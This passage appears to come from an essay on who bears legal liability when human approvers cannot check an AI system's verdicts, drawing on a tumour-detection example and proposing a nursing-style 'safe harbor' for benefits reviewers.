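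Sometimes an approver couldn't check the AI's verdict however much time she had. Htin describes a hospital that uses AI to find tumors from patterns in the pixels that no doctor can see. The burden of verifying the result, B, is practically infinite, so on this formula the doctor isn't negligent for approving a mistake. The patient then needs a claim against somebody else. Htin would make the hospital responsible for designing a workable collaboration between doctors and the AI, and for training staff on how the AI fails. He would also presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show it had followed a recognized risk standard.

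That last part could undo much of the benefit. A developer can complete every step of a risk framework on paper and still sell a tool that nobody can supervise. Evidence that real approvers catch the tool's errors, which is the kind Green asks for, would be a much better defense than complete paperwork.

Nursing has a precedent for protecting approvers who record that they couldn't check a verdict. In Texas, a nurse who believes in good faith that an assignment would make her violate her duty to patients can invoke "safe harbor" in writing. This protects her from retaliation by her employer and from losing her license over the assignment, and a committee reviews her request. A benefits reviewer could have a similar right to mark a verdict "approved without review", with the reason. Her office would then find it hard to claim it didn't know about the problem, and a claimant's lawyer could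 use the record to prove negligence.

A marked verdict shouldn't take effect until somebody with the time to read the file has done so, or the claimant would be no better off than before. A lazy reviewer might mark every case, but the time stamps would show whether she had been given an hour for each one or twenty seconds. The greater danger is that managers would discourage reviewers from using the mark. The protection would have to cover a reviewer's pay and performance ratings as well as her job, and the records would have to go to someone outside her office.
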